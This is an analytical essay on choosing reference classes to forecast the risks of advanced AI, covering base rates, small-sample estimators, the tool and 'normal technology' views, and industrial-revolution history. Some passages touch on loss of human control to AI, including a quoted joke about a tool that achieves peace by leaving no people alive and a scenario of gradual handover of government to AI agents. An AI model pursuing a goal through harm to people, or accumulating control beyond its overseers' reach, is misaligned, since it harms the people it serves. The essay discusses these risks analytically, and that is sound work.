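# Which past events is advanced AI like? Rival reference classes and the problem of choosing among them

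## What a reference class is, and why AI has several

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to estimate how the new one will turn out. For example, an insurer might price a driver's policy using the accident records of drivers of the same age. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had the outcome in question, here the share of those drivers who crashed. People who try to estimate the danger of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including systems beyond today's) often reason the same way. There are no past arrivals of advanced AI to count, so they count events they consider similar, such as new technologies or colonial conquests, and their estimate depends heavily on which events they choose.

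### The inside view and the outside view

The best-known argument for forecasting from reference classes is a story about a textbook. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from one of his books, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams that had started from scratch had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten.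 He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average.

They carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Fox knew the histories of the other teams but had not connected them with his own forecast, and his written guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. An inside view is a forecast made from the workings of the particular case, in this instance the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. An outside view is a forecast made from how similar past cases turned out. On Kahneman's account, the inside view failed because the first chapters were easier than the rest, and because nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses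 and bureaucratic crises that delayed the project. Each such mishap is unlikely, but a long project will probably meet some of them, and the completion times of other teams already reflect that. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, claimed more generally that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a baseline, the prediction to make about a case when you know only its category, and then adjusts for what is special about the case. Fox's "below average" was an adjustment of this kind, and it made a grim forecast slightly worse.

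One anecdote proves little, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers a fluke. Experiments provide better evidence, and *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarises several. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline on average, but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline on average. In another experiment, students who had pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details made the forecast worse.

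In all of these examples the reference class was fairly obvious. This year's essay belongs with last year's essays, and a team writing a curriculum belongs with other teams writing curricula. Kahneman endorses the outside view on the condition that the reference class be "properly chosen", but his story doesn't show how to choose one when the choice is hard.

### One man, three death rates

Suppose a White American man of 60 gave up smoking a year ago, and we want to estimate his chance of dying within ten years. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues, 2023) estimates such chances from US death records and health surveys. The chance is 14.5 percent for White men of 60 as a whole, 13.2 percent for former smokers among them, and 27.3 percent for current smokers. The man is a former smoker in the ordinary sense, but he also counts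 as a current smoker under the study's definition, because he has smoked within the past two years. All three descriptions are true of him, and the highest figure is about double the lowest.

This is the reference class problem: one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, so its probability depends on the class chosen.

Woloshin and colleagues counted recent quitters as current smokers, because more than 60 percent of quitters may relapse in the first two years. This is a decent way to classify them, since it uses knowledge of what produces the outcome. They also had plenty of data, including a national survey cohort of more than half a million people, but they divided people only by age, sex, race and smoking. They judged that tailoring the charts to drug use, obesity, family history and other factors would add a good deal of uncertainty, because reliable risk models for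 many of those factors do not exist. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely, but eventually it contains too few cases.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century and separated a mild form from a severe one. In the mild form, one class sits inside another, as 60-year-old smokers sit inside the class of 60-year-olds. A forecaster can then use the narrower class as long as it has enough cases. In the severe form, the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined a consumptive Englishman thinking of moving to Madeira, and supposed that living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Without separate records for consumptive Englishmen, the statistics can't settle whether the move would help him. Venn thought most people would go by the man's disease rather than his nationality, but he pointed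 out that this relies on medical knowledge from outside the statistics. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, restated the difficulty in the twentieth century as the problem of the reference class. Philosophers have since proposed several rules for solving it, but they still disagree about them.

### Five classes for AI

The reference classes people propose for AI overlap, as Englishmen and consumptives do, and nobody has records for the overlap. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) set out to collect reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt, a gap Freitas-Groff explains by saying that superhuman AI is, in a real sense, unprecedented.

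Five candidates recur in the wider debate. Some people class AI with ordinary tools and general-purpose technologies, pointing out that people build it, sell it and use it for their own ends. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread across most of the economy, keep improving and make further inventions possible. Others compare AI to the industrial revolution, with machines taking over a broad range of human work and transforming the economy. A third candidate is the arrival of a more capable species, as when humans reached continents full of large animals. The newcomer can outthink the residents and may compete with them for resources. The fourth, contact between technologically unequal societies, involves a similar imbalance of power, but both sides are people, who can trade, bargain and form alliances as well as fight. The fifth is the emergence of human intelligence, when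 a new and much more general kind of intelligence appeared in a world that had nothing comparable.

Each of these has some truth in it, as did each description of the man who had stopped smoking. Forecasters who favour different ones can always reply to each other, and critics call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis".

After choosing one of the five classes, a forecaster still has to decide how narrowly to define it. In the comments under *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that people facing AI would be more like other kinds of human facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths facing humans, because the two sides would compete for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff largely agreed, and had found the base rate for that narrower class very unclear, though probably close to the one for species in general. The narrower class may well be the better match, but it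 has far fewer members.

A reference class differs from a collection of precedents, although writers on AI use both. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay, lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical episodes in which something similar happened. These precedents are a fair reply to anyone who thinks such things cannot happen. They don't provide a base rate, because that would require also counting all the comparable episodes in which nothing went wrong.

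### Three outcomes that come apart

Fox's class of curriculum teams supplied two numbers, one for how often teams finished and one for how long they took, and neither could be worked out from the other. Forecasts about AI also need separate estimates, which is easy to miss because "catastrophe" can refer to any of three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every member of the affected group, which for AI means all humans. Mass death is the death of at least a tenth of the affected population within about a decade, short of extinction. Loss of power is the affected group's lasting loss of control over its resources and future, whether or not its members survive.

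Many historical events had one of these outcomes without the others. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in a few years but did not put the survivors under anyone's lasting control. A conquered people may survive in large numbers and never get its land back. So a class with an extinction rate of zero can have any rate of lost power, including 100 percent. If someone argues that AI is safe because unequal societies seldom exterminated one another to the last person, they have given evidence about extinction but very little about the risk of losing control.

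A reference class also depends on the threshold for including an event. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt looks separately at events that killed a significant share of humanity and at extinctions of species. He counts 11 events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. Raising the threshold to 10 percent can only shorten that list, and raising it to 100 percent empties it, because humans are still alive. The second class does include extinctions, but only of other animals.

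The base rates also come in different units. A count of disasters over time gives a rate per century or per year, whereas the base rate for invading species or colonial contact is a share of encounters. To convert between them, a forecaster has to assume how long the dangerous period lasts or how many encounters there will be.

### Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

Suppose the class and the outcome are settled, and the outcome occurred in s of the n cases. The obvious estimate of the base rate is s/n. With few cases this behaves badly, because a run of cases without the outcome gives a probability of exactly zero and an unbroken run of occurrences gives exactly one. Nobody should be certain of anything on the strength of five cases. The usual repair is

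(s + a) / (n + 2a)

where a is a small positive number. It works as if the forecaster had seen a extra cases with the outcome and a extra cases without it before looking at any data.

In the Bayesian derivation, the forecaster describes uncertainty about the true rate with a prior, a distribution over all the rates from 0 to 1. If the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to a, then the average of the updated distribution after s occurrences in n cases is the expression above. This average is also the probability that the next case will have the outcome. Setting a = 1 makes every rate equally likely at the start and gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used and Venn later named. Setting a = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on rates near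 0 and near 1. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, object that both priors are supposed to express ignorance yet produce different answers from the same data. Their estimator needs no prior, and when every case has had the outcome, it generally gives a value between the estimates from those two priors.

A medical example shows how much this can matter. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, or 0.15 percent. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. Laplace's rule puts the next patient's chance of a reaction at 1/169, or 0.59 percent, and the Jeffreys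 prior puts it at 0.5/168, or 0.30 percent. So the new agent looks either about four times or twice as dangerous as the old one, even though no patient in the report reacted to it.

Winkler and colleagues object to the symmetrical priors behind both figures, because such a prior puts half of its probability on reaction rates above 50 percent, which nobody would believe of such an agent. They suggest a prior centred on the old agent's 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.75 percent. The estimate then drops to 0.022 percent, roughly a twenty-seventh of Laplace's figure. This seems right for the contrast agent. But the better prior came from the old agent's record, which is another reference class, and someone had to judge that the old agent was similar enough to use. Where people dispute what the new thing resembles, they will also dispute which prior to use.

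Here is how the two standard choices of a compare for other counts:

| Cases (n) | Occurrences (s) | s/n | Laplace (a = 1) | Jeffreys (a = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 40.2% | 40.1% |

With 40 occurrences in 100 cases, the choice of *a* hardly matters, but with one case, or five, it moves the answer by several percentage points. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains this by rewriting Laplace's rule as a weighted average of the observed frequency and one half, with a weight of 2/(n + 2) on the one half. The weight on the one half, which is fixed before anyone looks at history, is about 2 percent at n = 100 and 50 percent at n = 2. For outcomes that have never occurred, the choice of *a* matters at any sample size. As uneventful cases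 accumulate, both estimates shrink towards zero, but Laplace's approaches twice the Jeffreys estimate.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and share one underlying rate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example of how it fails when they don't. A child who has lived ten years gets an 11/12 chance of living through the next, while a man of 80 gets 81/82, so the formula makes the old man more likely to survive the year. Historical cases break the assumption in less obvious ways. If a single empire or disease accounts for a dozen of the conquests on a list, those twelve cases carry much less information than twelve unconnected ones would, and using n = 12 makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

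## Ordinary tools and general-purpose technologies

Someone who calls AI "just another technology" may mean either of two things. The first is that AI is a tool, so it does what its user directs. The second is that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, so it will spread slowly through the economy and people will have time to adapt. One can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, domesticated animals appear on the best-known list of general-purpose technologies, but an ox isn't a tool in the first sense, because it has wishes of its own and sometimes acts on them.

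### Google Maps and the tool argument

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made an influential case for the first claim. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected a vastly intelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless its designers got its goals exactly right. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, and he gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it has no reason to trick him, because it isn't pursuing a goal.

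In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the answer to a person, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky observed that practically all existing software can run this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them. He concluded that a tool should be our default picture of a very general AI. This argument uses all the software written so far as its reference class.

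Karnofsky answered some obvious objections. He said a tool that needed more data could specify what people should collect and why. It could also help improve itself, in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds. He thought people who built agents to outrace their rivals would be recklessly ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

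Readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about this argument, doubted that people would refrain from letting tools act without approval. One pointed to self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and autopilots, which would lose much of their speed advantage if a person had to approve each step. Another joked about a tool that works out how to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter, after which there is peace within two years but no people are left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, objected to arguing from Google Maps and called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis".

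The early chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's view. They could discuss almost any subject but only gave answers, so a very general AI evidently didn't have to be much of an agent. Then developers connected the models to code editors, browsers and command lines, and trained them to carry out long tasks. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, sometimes working in large teams. The commenters were right about the demand for agents. Karnofsky was right that execution could be a separate step, but this made it easy to add as well as to leave out.

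The models also lack the transparency he had in mind, because a language model doesn't normally produce a complete list of possible actions, each with a score, for people to check. Agents still partly resemble tools, since a person sets the task and can usually stop them, but supervising an agent for a day is more like managing a contractor than reading a map. To class such agents with tools, we'd need evidence that they stick to what their users want, and the good record of route planners isn't evidence of that.

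### What makes a technology general-purpose

The second claim does not depend on whether AI is an agent. The usual three criteria for a general-purpose technology are that it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They come from *General purpose technologies ‘Engines of growth’?* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The electric motor, for example, made it worth inventing the power drill and the domestic refrigerator. The third criterion helps to explain why these technologies spread slowly. Better motors are worth developing only if people invent machines to use them, and those machines are worth inventing only if good motors exist, so motor makers and machine inventors each have a reason to wait for the other.

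ORF, an Indian think tank, credits AI with all three features, and few people on any side of the debate would disagree.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005). Their list starts with the domestication of plants and animals, about ten thousand years ago, and runs through writing, bronze, printing, the steam engine and electricity to the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. A few entries are ways of organising work, such as the factory system and lean production.

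### Electric motors in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how electricity, one of the 24 technologies, spread. Inventors had working dynamos by the 1870s, and the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Yet according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's findings, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to get half their power from electric motors.

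The first factories to switch from steam to electricity didn't gain much. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. As Creative Strategies' *AI Is Our Electricity Moment* describes, many firms replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big improvement came later, when they put smaller motors at each station, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and run one without turning all the others. But this took new floor plans, new roles for workers and sometimes new buildings, and an owner whose steam plant still ran well had little reason to scrap it. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David linked this to the spread of the smaller motors. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, an essay on AI's place in this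 history, puts the delay from the dynamo to the reorganised factory at nearly half a century.

Steam had also been slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy for their progress to show.

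These delays gave people time to deal with the dangers. Electric wiring started fires, and the United States had its first National Electrical Code in 1897, when very few factories ran on electric motors. But people don't always use that time. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and refinery workers died of lead poisoning the following year, but the last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021.

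### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

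They divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with a language model inside it. Adoption begins when people decide to use those products, perhaps to write simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws change to make full use of the technology, as factory owners rearranged their buildings around the electric motor. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in the laboratory doesn't speed up the later stages.

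Some of the delay arises because it is hard to make a product reliable. The magazine Prospect picks out two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospitals tried AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and these often failed in practice. (One well-known system took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor probably suspected an infection.) Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected, because so many unusual things happen on roads. Institutions cause further delays, which can be worse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

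The same guide explains that they find the delays reassuring because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and people can step in at many points between the invention and the harm. A doctor who wanted to leave diagnosis to a chatbot would have to deal with malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. These limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. *AI: A Normal Technology?*, an essay on the economics of this view, points out that the same frictions also hold back the benefits.

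Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't overcome the barriers to its spread. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, or making sure it has the goals they want, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The history of electrification is good evidence for the economic argument but much weaker evidence for the safety argument, because electric motors can't make plans, so electrification didn't test whether people can control a technology that can.

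The stated limits of this view have also changed. The 2025 guide said the view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the external bottlenecks would remain. A footnote conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By July 2026 this exception had moved from the footnote into the statement of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

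### What the 24 technologies did to people

None of the technologies on the list has caused human extinction, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one had, nobody would be alive to compile the list. The gains are easier to judge and are enormous. Farming lets the same land feed many more people than foraging did, and few of us would choose to live without writing, metals or electricity.

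The results were terrible for some groups. Slave traders used the three-masted sailing ship, one of the 24, to take about 12.5 million people from Africa. Motor vehicles are another, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) looks at seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed all of them into new institutions. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. European states and world trade absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it, and huge numbers of their people died. How often such changes turned out well therefore depends on whether we count outcomes for humanity as a whole or for each affected group. Makrehchi expects AI's typical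 effects to be governable but compares its worst risks to those of nuclear technology.

In the cases above, the victims lost power to other people. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to one kind of AI catastrophe, in which some people use AI to dominate others, and it gives no grounds for thinking this unlikely. It provides almost no evidence about a catastrophe in which people lose control to the AI itself. Domesticated animals are the closest case because they act for themselves, but they are much less intelligent than their owners.

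### How well AI fits in 2026

One old cause of delay, slow access to new technology, has largely gone. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s the price of a computer at first kept people from getting the internet at home. They tried it at work or at a friend's house instead, so they had some practice by the time they bought their own computer. AI companies, by contrast, release a new capability to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor initially attributed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias. They now think they were wrong, although they believe that instant release has sped up AI's real spread only slightly.

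The user numbers are large. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we should look at how much people use AI and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan noted in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

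Those figures are old by the standards of AI and predate agents that could do a day's programming. More recent opinion is divided. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), argued in November that people are fitting generative AI into their lives in an entirely ordinary and even boring way.

Programming ought to be a hard case for the theory, because AI has advanced so far there. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts that in May Anthropic said its Claude models wrote 80 percent of the code it merged into its software. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, useful output needn't rise to match. They say in the guide that the parts of a job AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, and that programmers who get their code faster still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone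 who wants it. These programmers would then be like the factories that bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Those factories eventually reorganised and productivity jumped, so a slow start wouldn't show that AI's effects will stay small.

There is also evidence on the exception Narayanan allows for. Salvaggio describes an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though it stressed that this figure was uncertain.

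A doubling of speed is far from an intelligence explosion, and it won't by itself make hospitals reorganise sooner. But an AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. If a danger could arise from a model's use inside the company, most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would not apply to that danger.

### Is "technology" too broad a class?

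The class of all technologies includes both toothbrushes and hydrogen bombs, so it seems unlikely to tell us much about AI. Some people defend it because it has the most cases and because, they argue, we can't justify a narrower class until we have an advanced AI to examine. This defence is poor because extra cases improve an estimate only if they have roughly the same underlying rate, and counting toothbrushes makes every other technology look safer without telling us anything about it.

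The best reply is to narrow the reference class from all technologies to general-purpose ones, because these share a mechanism. In the IMF article's examples, steam power meant moving workers into factories, electrification meant revamping production lines, and computers meant reshaping how firms handled administration. In each case the larger effects came only after many people had adopted the technology and reorganized their work around it, which explains why the effects came slowly and why people could influence them. We can expect the same of AI as long as its effects depend on people adopting it.

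This reply seems right for jobs, productivity and most everyday harms. It is weaker for catastrophes, partly because of how the list was compiled. Lipsey and his co-authors included only technologies that became widespread and had many uses, which leaves out anything too dangerous or too specialised to spread. Nuclear weapons, for example, are missing. The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, without anyone else needing to adopt the technology. The list also has fewer independent cases than its length suggests, since the railway and the iron steamship both depended on the steam engine, which is listed separately.

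Slow adoption might not prevent a catastrophe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a change can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Suppose a government handed its decisions to AI agents one department at a time over thirty years. Each step might be voluntary and make the department run better, yet by the end nobody might be able to take the decisions back. Delay helps only if people can see where the changes are leading and still have the means to stop them.

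Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that past technologies show how likely extinction is. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a reference class is useful only to the extent that the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one. They thought earlier technical breakthroughs could offer qualitative insight into AI, but that no class of past events was similar enough to human extinction by AI to estimate its probability.

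## The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution changed the growth rate of the world economy, which most inventions, including famous ones like writing and plastics, left about the same. For most of the past 7,000 years world output doubled about every 900 years, and then within a few centuries it began to double about every 15. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and explains why such changes are rare. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a much better version of any one of them makes the whole tractor only slightly better. The world economy has far more parts, so even a spectacular invention normally speeds it up very little.

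Hanson finds only one other clear case, the start of farming, though the first appearance of humans may be another. Putting AI in this class is therefore a bigger claim than comparing it to electricity, and is based on two or three cases instead of 24.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled economic history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so he used a series, mostly by the economic historian Brad DeLong, that infers it from estimates of population. His preferred model gave these results:

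| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The odd date for industry comes from the way the model joins one mode to the next. If x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one, total output is

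(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the older and newer contributions add up. A larger a makes the switch between them sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry, the best-fitting a was 0.094, perhaps because farms and factories made each other more productive. That transition was so slow that industry's contribution overtook the older one only in 2020.

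Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones, which implied that the world economy would eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His dates for the change ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used and what he held constant. Two of those dates had already passed when he wrote.

Hanson wrote in a May 2000 draft that it was hard to avoid the conclusion that such a change was likely within a century, but in the abstract of a later version he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" it. The weaker wording is right. The series has 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC. A simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simpler one forecast 35-fold growth over the next century and his preferred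 one 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years, so there is no sign yet of the 6.3-year mode. A researcher who had also modelled long-run growth said in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add nothing to informal debate.

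Hanson has a better argument for expecting AI to cause the next speed-up, an inside view that doesn't depend on the curve or the figures for hunter-gatherers. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he points out that farming, mining, energy and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in one of them can't do much for the whole economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of income. Machines that could do most human mental work would remove the main limit on growth, because a company can copy a machine far faster than parents can raise and educate a child.

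Hanson expects mixed results for people. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes how machines at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more valuable, which raises wages. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall steeply. In the magazine article, he adds that anyone who owned even a small part of the new wealth could live comfortably, and that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. But he was picturing computer copies of human brains, which would make friends and trade much as people do. We have less reason to assume this of AI systems that are not copies of human brains.

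### What workers gained, and when

Britain industrialised first, and its records are good enough to show how ordinary people fared. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning how much a wage would buy:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

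Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1800 and 1830, as the famous inventions came into use, real wages did not grow. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. In Allen's model, the new technology made capital more valuable, and capitalists reinvested their profits until there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

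Health also improved slowly. The statistician William Farr estimated that life expectancy at birth in 1841 was about 41 years in England and Wales, but only 26 in Liverpool. The national figure reached about 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century, and a British baby born today can expect to live to about 81.

Economists disagree about how long workers waited for their wages to rise and why. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, a later restatement of his argument, Allen (2021) estimates that average real wages were flat from 1770 to 1840. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the main winners, but Allen is not convinced by Clark's wage or output estimates. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster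 than real wages, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true if the things workers bought, such as bread, became more expensive relative to the things they made, such as cloth. Some economists blame the high price of food on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain.

If Crafts is right, the machines did less harm than Allen's account implies. Crafts wrote in a working-paper version that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". Allen's own figures are partly consistent with this. At the prices of the time, labour's share fell only from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Still, the cause made little difference to people who had to buy bread. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who are generally sceptical of alarm about technology, concede that by many estimates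 wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up.

The averages don't show how badly some workers did. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened to cotton workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, so many former spinners became handloom weavers, and for about twenty years weaving was a good trade. Then factories adopted the power loom. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and within a few decades a smaller number of lower-paid factory workers had replaced several hundred thousand of them.

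The economist David Ricardo lived through both changes. In 1817 he told a correspondent that no new machine entirely replaces human labour, and the history of spinning seemed to support him. By 1821 he had changed his mind and added a chapter on machinery to his best-known book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably influenced him. If so, he had been using spinning as a reference class for weaving, and the two must have looked about as similar as any two cases could.

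### How workers gained power

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages eventually rose because both technology and politics changed. Employers base hiring on what one more worker would add, and a machine that takes over a job can lower that amount even as it raises average output per worker. From the railway age of the 1830s, and more widely after about 1850, industry also created new tasks that needed people. Workers also needed the power to insist on a share of the gains, but early factory workers had no legal right to bargain as a group, and fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832. Makrehchi draws a similar lesson for AI, and expects bargaining power and market concentration to shape the results more than the technology does.

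Political change came slowly. In August 1819, with the weavers' grievances still fresh, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what is now known as the Peterloo Massacre. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote mainly to middle-class men. About a third of men could vote after 1867 and more than half after 1884. Nearly all men and many women over 30 gained the vote in 1918, and women gained it on equal terms with men in 1928.

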